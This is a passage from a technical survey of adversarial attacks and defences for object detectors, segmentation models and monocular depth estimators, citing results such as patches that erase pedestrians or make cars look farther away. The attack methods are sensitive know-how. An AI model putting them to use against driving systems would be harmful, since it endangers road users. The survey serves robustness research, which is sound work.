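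Adding perturbations together strengthened the attack somewhat. On 110 images, the sum of four perturbations, from two detectors and two segmentation networks, lowered the ResNet-based R-FCN from 80.20 to 64.52 mAP, while the best of the four lowered it only to 73.86. The sum was larger than any of its parts, but size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because shuffled sums of two perturbations had almost no effect in similar tests.

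### Adversarial training and the claims that failed

Adversarial training carries over to detectors if the developer uses the detector's own loss. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested three published defences of this kind and found all three weaker than reported. Earlier tests had used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. Li and colleagues kept the budget of 8/255 but took 20 steps of 2/255 each. One defence's score under attack fell from a reported 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. That defence relied on a component that recognised attacked images, which a series of small steps could evade.

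Developers normally build a detector on a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Earlier defences started from an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only on the much smaller detection dataset. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet. They then continued adversarial training on the whole detector, with a learning rate ten times lower for the backbone to preserve what it had learned.

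An attack on the class scores reduced the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 80.4 to 0.1, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An adversarially trained version with an ordinary backbone scored 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under the same attack. With the robust backbone, those scores rose to 69.7 and 32.2. An attack on box positions did less harm, leaving the detector with the robust backbone at 51.8.

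On the harder COCO dataset, with a budget of 4/255, three very different detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack. Switching Faster R-CNN to a more robust backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised its score from 25.5 to 32.4. The two best redesigned versions both reached 33.3, with clean scores of 55.0 and 56.5. They lost about 40% of their clean scores, while the leading ImageNet classifier loses about a fifth of its accuracy at the same budget. The metrics differ, but the classifiers also faced a stronger test, AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues found too slow to run on detectors. The three ResNet-50 detectors did worst on small objects, scoring only 5.3 to 6.4 under attack on the stricter COCO average over ten IoU thresholds.

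Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack that the developer trained on. *PBCAT* (2025) trained an FCOS detector on patches as well as small perturbations. Under a patch attack on pictures of people, the detector scored 58.0, 28.1 points more than one trained only on small perturbations. In *AdROD* (2026), the weaker of two adversarially trained baselines had been trained on a different type of patch and a different class of object from those in the test.

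### Attacks on transformer detectors

Many of the strongest current detectors are detection transformers. DETR, the first of them, does without anchors and NMS. Its backbone produces a grid of features, or tokens, and an encoder updates each token with information from the others. Each of a fixed set of queries then uses the result to return one box or nothing. In the encoder, attention weights determine how much each token takes from every other. The encoder computes raw scores and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. If a token on the van has raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three places in the image, its weights are 84%, 11% and 4%.

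Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, showed that this design gives no special protection. PGD with a budget of 10/255 and the smaller of two step sizes reduced a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.0 to 9.5 mAP on COCO. They defined the transfer rate as the second model's drop in mAP points divided by the drop for the model attacked directly. Between DETR variants, PGD's transfer rate was 94% to 109%. From that DETR to Faster R-CNN, it was 54.8% on COCO and 77.6% on KITTI's driving scenes.

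The transfer to Faster R-CNN is far stronger than any that Xie and colleagues saw between different backbones, though Nazeri and colleagues call it limited. A likely reason is that this Faster R-CNN also had a ResNet-50 backbone. Li and colleagues likewise found that attacks transferred more easily between their adversarially trained detectors when the detectors shared a backbone than when they shared the rest of the design.

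*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025) introduced a stronger attack, AFOG, which learns a map of the image regions most worth changing while it computes the perturbation. In ten steps with a budget of 8/255, it reduced the mAP of twelve detection transformers by factors of 2.5 to 14. A variant that tries to make every object vanish lowered mAP further for most of them. DETA's mAP, for example, fell from 62.9 to 25.6 under the general attack and to 3.7 under the vanishing variant.

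AFOG disrupts attention only as a side effect of raising the detection loss. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attack attention directly, without using the detection loss. They run the detector on the clean image, find the tokens inside its confident detections and record their raw attention scores. They then create a corrupted version of those scores and use PGD to find a perturbation that brings the real scores as close to it as possible. In dispersion, all the corrupted scores are equal, so the van's token would take a third of its information from each of the three places. In re-ranking, the order of the scores is reversed, so the weights would become 4%, 26% and 71%.

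With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, dispersion reduced the ResNet-50 DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise with the same budget left it at 39.9. The three other ways of corrupting the scores that were tested, including re-ranking, also brought it below 3, so the exact form of the disruption matters little for this detector.

The table compares mAP on COCO before and after the attacks. DINO here is a detection transformer that can use various backbones and is unrelated to the DINOv3 backbone. It uses deformable attention, in which each token attends to a few chosen points instead of the whole image.

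| Detector and backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Attention, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

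Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with the general form of AFOG and claim the best result on nearly every detector. Against the vanishing form, dispersion does better only on the two DETR models. Re-ranking does better on DINO with Swin-L, where it reduces mAP to 1.44, but they don't report its results for the other backbones. Attacking attention is therefore clearly the most effective method against DETR's original design and about as effective as older methods against newer designs. It also transfers between the two designs when both use a ResNet-50, reducing DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19 and DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35.

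Both papers list DAG among the weaker attacks, leaving 28.6 mAP on DETR and 50.7 on DINO with Swin-L. Those perturbations came from a different detector and had twice the budget, so the figures show how poorly DAG transfers, not how it would do with access to the transformer. Patches also work against transformers. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam et al., 2025) used one patch to steer deformable attention towards a second patch containing the adversarial pattern, and reduced detection on COCO to 0%.

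### Limiting how far the output can move

Instead of training against particular attacks, a developer can build the network so that small changes in the image can't produce large changes in the output. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

where ‖δ‖₂, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change could together magnify it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't magnify it at all.

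*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, July 2026) applied this to the one-stage detector SSD. It forced the convolutional layers to have a constant of 1 and replaced most other operations with ones that preserve the size of a change. A second version, SLipSSD, relaxes the constraint by rescaling the layers to improve accuracy on clean images. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed.

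On PASCAL VOC, with an L2 budget of 3, the ordinary SSD fell from 78.7 mAP to 1.8 under a PGD attack on its class scores, and to 0.0 under DAG. LipSSD scored 16.6 under PGD and 25.7 under DAG, but only 56.6 on clean images. SLipSSD lay in between, with 65.1 on clean images, 7.4 under PGD and 7.0 under DAG.

The loss in accuracy on clean images was much smaller on KITTI, which has three classes. LipSSD scored 76.8 there, against 79.8 for the ordinary SSD, and PGD with a budget of 1 reduced them to 65.3 and 22.9 respectively. On LARD, a dataset of airport runways seen from approaching aircraft, LipSSD's clean score of 94.8 nearly matched the ordinary detector's 95.1, but PGD reduced it to 22.4, against 2.6 for the ordinary one. A Lipschitz version of FCOS kept a score of 67.1 under attack on LARD but lost almost eight points on clean images.

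These budgets are not comparable with the 8/255 of the earlier attacks. An L2 budget of 3, spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, allows a change of about 1.5 brightness levels per value. A budget of 1 on the 1,024 × 1,024 images used for KITTI and LARD allows about a seventh of a level. The attacker may concentrate the change in one place, but the total is small. The KITTI result therefore shows robustness to much weaker attacks than those Li and colleagues used.

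Lébé and colleagues also combined the constraint with adversarial training on VOC and raised the budget to 5. SLipSSD scored slightly below an adversarially trained SSD on the two attacks used in training, for example 13.2 against 16.8 when the attack targeted class scores. It scored higher, by up to 15 points, on the four attacks that neither model had trained on, so the constraint partly offsets adversarial training's dependence on familiar attacks.

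### What a guarantee for a detector covers

A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output by more than a stated amount. The proof is simple for a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the top score leads the next by 1.4, no change to the input with an L2 norm below 1.4/√2, or about 1, can change the label. LipSSD has no such guarantee because it constrains neither the part that predicts box positions nor the effect of NMS on the final list.

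Another route, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. One adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and takes the most common label. *Position* (2025), a paper on how far such guarantees provide security, gives the radius within which that label can't change:

r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the share of copies with the top label, p₂ is an upper bound on the share with the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The bounds are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

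Voting over noisy copies of an image doesn't work for a detector, because it returns a varying number of boxes with coordinates. Median Smoothing, which Lébé and colleagues describe in a review of such methods, takes the median of the outputs instead. If the attacker's budget is half of σ, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs for the unattacked image. For example, if those percentiles for the left edge of a box are 208 and 214 pixels, the attacker can't move the edge outside that range. The guarantee also covers classes, but the published version needs 2,000 passes through the detector for each image, which would take about 80 seconds at the 25 frames a second that Li and colleagues measured for a Faster R-CNN.

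Other researchers have proved bounds by calculation instead of sampling, on much smaller problems. For detectors that look for a single object, one group bounds the lowest IoU that an attack can cause. Another has certified a modified YOLO that finds runways in crops of 128 × 128 pixels. Neither approach yet extends to large detectors or datasets.

Even a complete guarantee would cover only the stability of a detector's output, not its correctness. If a detector misses the cyclist in the clean photograph, a valid certificate could guarantee that it will miss the cyclist in every slightly altered copy. The guarantee also would not cover changes outside the budget. For example, turning a 10 × 10-pixel black square white is a change with an L2 norm of 17.3, more than three times the largest budget in the LipSSD experiments.

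## Semantic segmentation: attacking every pixel at once

A segmentation model makes a separate decision for every pixel, or more than half a million decisions for a street scene of 1,024 × 512 pixels. An attacker can't change them one by one, because neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping regions of the image, so a change that turns one pixel from "person" into "road" also affects the pixels around it. Yet two 2017 papers by the same four researchers at Bosch and the University of Freiburg showed that an attacker can control the whole segmentation map quite closely.

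### Erasing pedestrians from a street scene

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Fischer, Kumar and colleagues tried to remove every person from a model's output while leaving the rest unchanged. They attacked FCN-8s, an early segmentation network with a VGG backbone, on images from Cityscapes.

The researchers built the target map from the model's output on the clean image, keeping every label except "person". Each person pixel took the label of the nearest non-person pixel, so a pedestrian's feet might be relabelled as road and their shoulders as building. The attack then changed the image in steps of one brightness level to bring the model's output closer to this map.

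With a perturbation limit of about 10/255, the attack hid more than 85% of the person pixels and left the predictions for more than 97% of the other pixels unchanged. Both figures compare the attacked output with the clean output, so pedestrians the model had already missed don't count. In one example the researchers kept only the noise that fell on the people, and most of the person pixels still disappeared.

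This attack needs a new computation for every image. A car's camera might record 20 frames a second, as *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any image. They averaged the gradient over m training images at every step:

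Ξ ← clip( Ξ − α · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(xₖ + Ξ), tₖ) ) )

Ξ is the shared perturbation, tₖ is the target map for training image xₖ, and clipping keeps every entry of Ξ within the budget. After 60 steps, they tested the perturbation on 500 images not used to compute it.

In the first experiment, the target output was the segmentation map of one particular street, whatever the input showed. Such an attack would suit someone who wants a fixed surveillance camera to keep reporting an empty shop during a burglary. The output matched the target on 60.9% of pixels at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and on 91.0% at 10/255. The noise resembled the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings.

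The second experiment aimed to remove pedestrians from the segmentation. Pedestrians fill so few pixels that, with every pixel weighted equally, the attack's objective depended mostly on preserving the background, and the attack hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues then weighted each pedestrian pixel at 0.9999 and every other pixel at 0.0001, so pedestrians filling 1% of an image would account for about 99% of the total weight. This hid 92% of pedestrian pixels on new images but preserved only 86% of the background, and the researchers thought a person inspecting the patchy output would probably become suspicious.

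The same noise hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels on CamVid, another driving dataset. It gave much less control over other networks' output. On PSPNet, a more accurate network, the fixed-scene perturbation reduced mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8, but the output's IoU with the attacker's target map was only 9.5%. Targeted attacks on classifiers similarly tend to miss their target class when they transfer to another network. Both papers assume an attacker who can edit the digital image, and Metzen and colleagues say their method doesn't directly give an attack in the physical world.

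### Pixels that are already wrong

Raising the loss brings an attacker closer to a wrong label from a classifier, but a segmentation model's loss can keep rising while the number of wrong pixels stays the same.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the score for that class has size 1 − p. Suppose the model still labels one of the cyclist's pixels correctly, with p = 0.9, and the attack has already turned another into "road", with p = 0.01. The derivative has size 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.99 for the second. If half the pixels in the image are like the first and half are like the second, about 91% of the total comes from pixels that are already misclassified, where the attacker has nothing left to gain.

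Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two sums and changed their weights as the attack went on:

L = (1 − λ) · Σ over correct pixels of Lᵢ + λ · Σ over wrong pixels of Lᵢ, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ starts at 0, so the misclassified pixels have no influence on the first step. At step 5, λ is 0.1, and the two pixels from the example have about equal influence, at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. By step 20, λ is 0.475, and the attack is nearly ordinary PGD.

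The attack has to add the misclassified pixels back into the loss because, if it ignores them, later steps can accidentally make some of them correct again. Dense Adversary Generation ignores them, and it did less damage than SegPGD in Gu and colleagues' comparison.

Their experiments also showed that testing with a short attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A PSPNet adversarially trained on Cityscapes with three-step PGD scored 71.28 mIoU on clean images. It scored 28.79 after ten steps of PGD at 8/255, but only 3.95 after 100 steps. Training with SegPGD instead of PGD raised the 100-step score to 13.04. Using seven attack steps in training instead of three helped more than switching to SegPGD, giving scores of 22.80 with PGD and 23.13 with SegPGD.

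### Does the architecture matter?

Several years earlier, Arnab, Miksik and Torr had compared eight architectures, none of them adversarially trained, in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They measured the share of its clean IoU that each network kept under attack. Networks with ResNet backbones generally kept more than those with VGG backbones. Size did not predict robustness well. On Cityscapes, E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB.

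The most robust network was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of full resolution and, at each pixel, keeps the most confident of the three predictions. It did better under attack than PSPNet, although PSPNet was more accurate on clean images. A perturbation computed at one resolution has little effect at another. One computed on the half-size image did not lower the score of the full-size version of DeepLab, while one computed at full size cut it to 15.5% of its clean score.

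However, an attacker who knows about the three resolutions can target them together, and the multiscale network kept only 21.5% under such an attack. Random JPEG compression and blurring of the input similarly gave only a marginal benefit once Arnab and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over the random changes, though both had looked like strong defences before that.

On PASCAL VOC, the gaps between networks were wider under a single-step attack than under a stronger iterative one. None of the networks did well against the iterative attack, even though it took just ten steps at a budget of 8/255. So among normally trained networks, the choice of architecture probably gives little protection against a determined attacker. Developers can now check this for a particular network with *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and the harder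 ADE20K.

### A harder test for robust models

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduces the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), a test for segmentation similar in approach to AutoAttack. SEA runs three attacks of 300 steps each and keeps the most damaging results. The first uses a loss whose gradient shrinks to zero as the model becomes confidently wrong about a pixel. The second drops wrong pixels from the loss. The third also drops them, and divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class. A small class such as cyclists then counts as much as a large one such as road, which suits the attack to mIoU, an average over classes.

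All three start with a limit of twice the permitted budget, which makes a damaging perturbation easier to find, then lower the limit to 1.5 times the budget and finally to the budget itself.

The table gives mIoU. DDC-AT is an earlier adversarially trained model, and the robust UPerNets are Croce and colleagues' own.

| Model and dataset | Budget | Clean | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
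| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 2/255 | 76.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 75.9 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | 12/255 | 75.9 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Robust UPerNet, ADE20K | 4/255 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Robust UPerNet, ADE20K | 8/255 | 31.7 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

DDC-AT appears much less robust under stronger attacks. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, Gu and colleagues measured a score of 28.46 after ten steps of PGD and 10.51 after 100. Under SEA, it scores 0.0 at 8/255 and barely more at 2/255.

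SEA has an unfair advantage in this table, since it uses three times as many steps as either of the other attacks. But the class-balanced attack alone, with the same 300 steps as SegPGD, brought the UPerNet on PASCAL VOC down to 6.7 at 12/255, against SegPGD's 15.8. Most of the improvement there comes from the better attack, not the extra computation. SEA has no component that works without gradients, so it could still make a defence that hides them look stronger than it is.

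Croce and colleagues also explain that earlier adversarial training failed because developers started from ordinary ImageNet backbones and trained against attacks too weak to flip most pixels. On PASCAL VOC, 50 rounds of training against a two-step attack gave a model with an ordinary backbone a pixel accuracy of 2.6% at 4/255. The same training gave 86.7% when the backbone had already had adversarial training as a classifier, the remedy that Li and colleagues also found for detectors. Croce and colleagues' new losses didn't help in training, because they disregard confidently wrong pixels, which an attacker can ignore but a model has to learn from.

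*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) corrected the robustness estimates again by adding new attacks to the strongest existing ones. It found most of the leading robust models far more sensitive than their developers had reported. Different models often failed against different attacks, so a single attack, however strong, can't rank them reliably.

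### Models that segment on request

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta, has no fixed list of classes. A user gives it a prompt by clicking a point or drawing a box, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object there. SAM's image encoder computes features once for the whole picture, and a much smaller decoder combines them with the prompt.

*Attack-SAM* (2023) treated attacking the Segment Anything Model as an ordinary white-box problem. The attacker picks a point on an object, such as a van, and changes the image until the mask for that point is empty or much smaller. The single-step method worked and PGD worked better, but both require the attacker to know where the user will click.

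In *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) removed this requirement by attacking only the encoder. If an altered photograph of a street has nearly the same features as a photograph of a kitchen, the decoder will return the kitchen's masks wherever the user clicks. To help the attack transfer to models the attacker can't inspect, they also trained the perturbation to dominate the features even when the perturbation is mixed with random natural images.

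SAM 2 follows an object through a video after a prompt on the first frame. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduced the first universal perturbation against it that works across prompts, again by disrupting the encoder's features rather than any particular mask. SAM 3 accepts a concept in words, such as "cyclist", and marks every instance. It also estimates whether the concept appears in the image and multiplies each candidate's score by that estimate. If the estimate for "cyclist" drops from 0.9 to 0.05, a candidate with an initial score of 0.8 has its final score cut from 0.72 to 0.04, and every other cyclist's score falls in the same proportion. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this shared estimate as a new target for universal attacks.

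*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports the strongest result so far. While computing the noise, the attack repeatedly searches for the points, boxes and phrases it works least well against, then optimises the noise for those prompts. One perturbation, added to frames from different videos, reduced the average mIoU of several concept-segmentation models to below 5% with text prompts on SA-CO, a dataset built for this task. Training on an enormous variety of images evidently does not make a model safer from such attacks. The attacks alter digital images, so they are more relevant to someone who uploads a picture than to someone standing at a roadside.

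### Billboards and posters

For a car, a printed pattern is the more realistic threat. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patches pasted into Cityscapes images, placed on billboards in the CARLA driving simulator, and printed on a poster in a real street. Most of the same team extended the work in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022). Both papers focus on networks fast enough to run in a vehicle.

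They adapted the loss for much the same reason as SegPGD. They computed one gradient for the pixels still classified correctly and another for those already misclassified, scaled the two to equal length, and weighted the first by the share of pixels still classified correctly. They left out the pixels under the patch so that the attack would target the rest of the scene.

The next table, from Rossolini and colleagues, compares the mIoU on Cityscapes for patches with a random pattern and patches with an adversarial one. The scores count only pixels outside the patches. The full image measures 1,024 × 2,048 pixels.

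| Network | One patch, 150 × 300 | One patch, 300 × 600 | Two patches, 212 × 424 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 76 → 62 | 75 → 43 | 68 → 21 |
| BiSeNet | 67 → 48 | 65 → 22 | 60 → 20 |
| DDRNet | 77 → 70 | 76 → 53 | 72 → 35 |

In these tests, the patches also caused errors outside the area they covered. With the larger single patch, which covers less than 9% of the image, ICNet loses 32 points on the rest. Two patches with the same total area do more harm to all three networks, probably because more of the scene lies close to a patch. Nesti and colleagues found PSPNet far more vulnerable than the fast networks, with an mIoU of 1% with the large patch present. PSPNet pools features from the whole image to capture context, which may let a local pattern affect the prediction at every pixel.

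But a patch's size in the image depends on distance. From twice as far away, a billboard fills a quarter of the area in a car's camera image, which is roughly the difference between the first two columns. The smaller patches lowered the three networks' scores by 7 to 19 points, compared with 23 to 43 for the larger ones.

The simulator results were weaker still. The researchers put patches on 3.75 by 7.5 metre billboards at three places in a virtual town, and optimised each patch using the billboard's exact position relative to the camera. They tested three networks at each place. Of the nine combinations, two lost 13 points of mIoU compared with a random pattern, and the other seven lost between 2 and 6. Patches optimised without any variation in view had been the most damaging on Cityscapes but had almost no effect in the simulator.

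For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues printed a poster measuring one metre by two and filmed it from a car. The poster altered a sizeable area of ICNet's output, while a random poster did not. Parts of the scene far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. They give no score for this test, and they had trouble finding a street corner that was both free of traffic and easy for the network to segment. This demonstration used a single network, so it can't show how often such a poster would work. They still concluded that the limited effects in the simulator and outdoors cast doubt on the practical relevance of these attacks.

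### What local damage means for a vehicle

A billboard usually stands beside the road, so errors around it tend to fall on pavement and buildings. mIoU doesn't measure whether an error is in the car's path. A 13-point drop might come from mislabelling a distant wall or a child at the kerb, but only the error on the child should change how the car drives.

Rossolini and colleagues came closer to answering that question with targeted patches. Two patches made DDRNet label the road as pavement, and its IoU for road fell from 97% to 0%. The same attack affected ICNet much less, lowering its score from 96% to 81%. Pedestrians were harder to erase, and DDRNet's IoU for them fell only from 65% to 26%. But the researchers computed each patch for one image and tested it on that image. They found it very difficult to make a targeted patch work across many images, which an attack on a moving car would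 require because the car's view changes with every frame.

Their proposed defence relies on the fact that a patch must cause unusually strong activations to influence the network. It sums such activations in one internal layer and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a preset threshold.

An attacker might do better to put the pattern where a small error matters. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a printed patch on a real cylinder made a network label the cylinder's pixels as a cube, although the scene contained only simple shapes. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) moved the patch onto the road surface, disguised as a manhole cover, and caused errors in both segmentation and depth models in a driving simulation. Errors there don't need to spread far, because the surface just ahead is where a car most needs the map to be right.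 But a wrong map is only a component-level success, and none of the billboard or poster experiments connected the segmentation model to a vehicle's brakes or steering.

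## Depth estimation: making objects look nearer or farther

A depth estimator predicts distances rather than labels, so the success of an attack depends on how much it increases or decreases them. If a car 10 metres ahead appears to be 11 metres away, probably nothing happens, but if it appears to be 30 metres away, software that relies on the depth map will brake too late.

### How a network judges distance from one picture

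A single photograph doesn't determine distance, because a toy car close to the lens can look the same as a real car far away. A monocular depth estimator has to rely on what it has learned about typical scenes. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, compared two cues that it might use, the object's size in the image and the place where it touches the ground:

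Z = f · H / h (from size) and Z = f · Y / y (from position)

An object's distance Z can be calculated from its size in the image, Z = fH/h, or from where it meets the ground, Z = fY/y. Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's true height, h is its height in the image in pixels, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how many pixels below the horizon the object meets the ground. If f is 720 pixels and the camera is 1.65 metres up, a car whose tyres touch the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres away, and one whose tyres touch it 30 pixels below the horizon is 39.6 metres away. To use the size formula, the network needs the object's true height. The position formula works for any object, but it assumes a flat road and a camera that doesn't tilt.

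The researchers cut cars out of photographs in the KITTI driving dataset, pasted them into other KITTI scenes, and varied their size and position separately. They tested MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the estimated distance increased roughly as it should, though slightly too much. When they shrank the car without moving it, the estimate didn't change.

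The network also needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. It treated a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road as flat road surface, but detected both once the researchers added a shadow underneath. A car's bottom and side edges alone produced an almost complete car in the depth map. Tilting the view also caused errors, because the depth map reflected only about 70% of the horizon's shift.

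These results come from one network and one dataset, and newer models may use other cues. *DepthCues* (2024) tests large pretrained models for six cues: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. For MonoDepth, at least, the estimated distance to a car depended heavily on a few edges, which suggests that an attacker might not have to change much.

### Small perturbations towards a chosen depth map

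Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, let the attacker choose a complete depth map as the target. The attack then minimises the relative gap between the network's output and that target, summed over all pixels i:

L = Σᵢ |f(x + δ)ᵢ − dᵢ| / dᵢ, with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here f is the network and d is the target map. If the network estimates a pixel's depth as 20 metres and the target is 22, that pixel contributes 2/22, or about 0.09.

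Dense Adversary Generation, the attack on detectors and segmentation models, has a second term that pushes the output away from its original value. This helps with classes, because any probability taken from "dog" has to go to other classes, but it works badly with distances. If the original estimate is 20 metres and the target is 22, the term keeps pushing the estimate up after it reaches 22. In the comparison, Dense Adversary Generation consistently missed the target by more than the simpler loss did.

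Wong and colleagues ran most of their tests on Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, with 200 KITTI street scenes. With a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, they made whole scenes appear 10% nearer or farther, missing the target by less than about 0.5% on average. With a tenth of that budget, or half a brightness level, they still came within about 3% of the target.

They could also remove a single pedestrian, cyclist or car from the depth map. The target map filled the object's outline with distances interpolated from its edge, so that the road seemed to continue through it. Other perturbations moved a cyclist sideways into the car's path or lifted a car into the air. People and traffic signs were harder to shift than vehicles. When the goal was to shift the distance of one category by 10%, the error was about 6% for people and signs and about 1% for vehicles.

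Turning the scene upside down was much harder, with an error of about 15% even at the largest budget. Parts of the cars and road stayed at the bottom of the depth map. When the researchers gave the network upside-down photographs, it still estimated that the lower half was nearer, even though that half showed the sky. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that position in the image strongly affects depth estimates.

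In another test, the attack could change only pixels outside the target object, but it still removed parts of the object from the depth map. The network therefore uses information from elsewhere in the scene. Wong and colleagues asked whether a billboard could make a nearby car disappear. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because it allowed changes everywhere around the object, while a billboard occupies only one place.

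Each perturbation took about 12 seconds to compute and worked on only one image. Perturbations made for one network didn't transfer to another, but a perturbation optimised for MonoDepth and Monodepth2 together fooled both as well as separate ones did. The researchers concluded that such attacks couldn't cause harm outside academic settings.

### Printed patches

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) reported the first physical attack on depth estimators. They optimised a patch to make the network assign a fixed distance of either 3 or 150 metres to the area the patch covered. As in other physical attacks, they averaged over random changes in the patch's size, angle, brightness and perspective.

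The patches worked against one of the two target networks, both as digital overlays and as prints in real scenes, but had much less effect on the other, more complex network. A printed patch with a target depth of 150 metres had almost no effect on the more complex network near the bottom of the image, where that network tends to predict short distances. It worked better near the top.

The errors stayed close to the patch. With such a patch on the back of a car, the estimated depth of most of the car would still be correct, and driving software might brake for it anyway. Later researchers therefore tried to change the estimated depth of the whole object.

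### From the patch to the whole car

Attacks that reward any depth error on the car tend to change mainly the pixels under the patch, where the predicted depth is easiest to change. *APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) changes the loss to counter this. If g is the gap between the predicted and target depth at a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, pixels under the patch contribute g² and pixels on the rest of the car contribute g. The slope of each term determines how strongly the attack pushes that pixel's depth toward the target. At a gap of 0.1, the slope is 0.2 under the patch and 1 elsewhere, so the push is five times stronger on the rest of the car.

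Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, used eᵍ for the rest of the car. This function rises more steeply than g² at every gap g. They also let the optimiser adjust the patch's shape and position. With a patch covering one ninth of the target car, the attack caused an average depth error of about 18 metres and affected over 98% of the car's area.

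The patch's shape made little difference. When the attack aimed to make the car look as far away as possible, the depth error was 19.2 metres for a quadrilateral, 19.2 for a rectangle and 19.3 for a circle. A rectangle with a fixed shape and position still reached 16.5 metres. The choice of loss terms mattered far more. The error fell to 7.3 metres with only the term for pixels under the patch, but was 17.7 metres with only the term for the rest of the car.

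A flat patch loses its effect when the camera doesn't have a clear view of it. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead covered the whole vehicle with a repeating pattern, which they optimised over many viewpoints and weather conditions in the CARLA driving simulator. The pattern also worked on other objects, causing average depth errors of 15.1 metres on buses and 8.4 metres on pedestrians.

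The table compares results for the three attacks. The first three rows and the test on a scale model are for Monodepth2. Each paper uses its own threshold for counting a pixel as affected.

| Attack | Test | Average error on target | Share of target affected | Threshold for "affected" |
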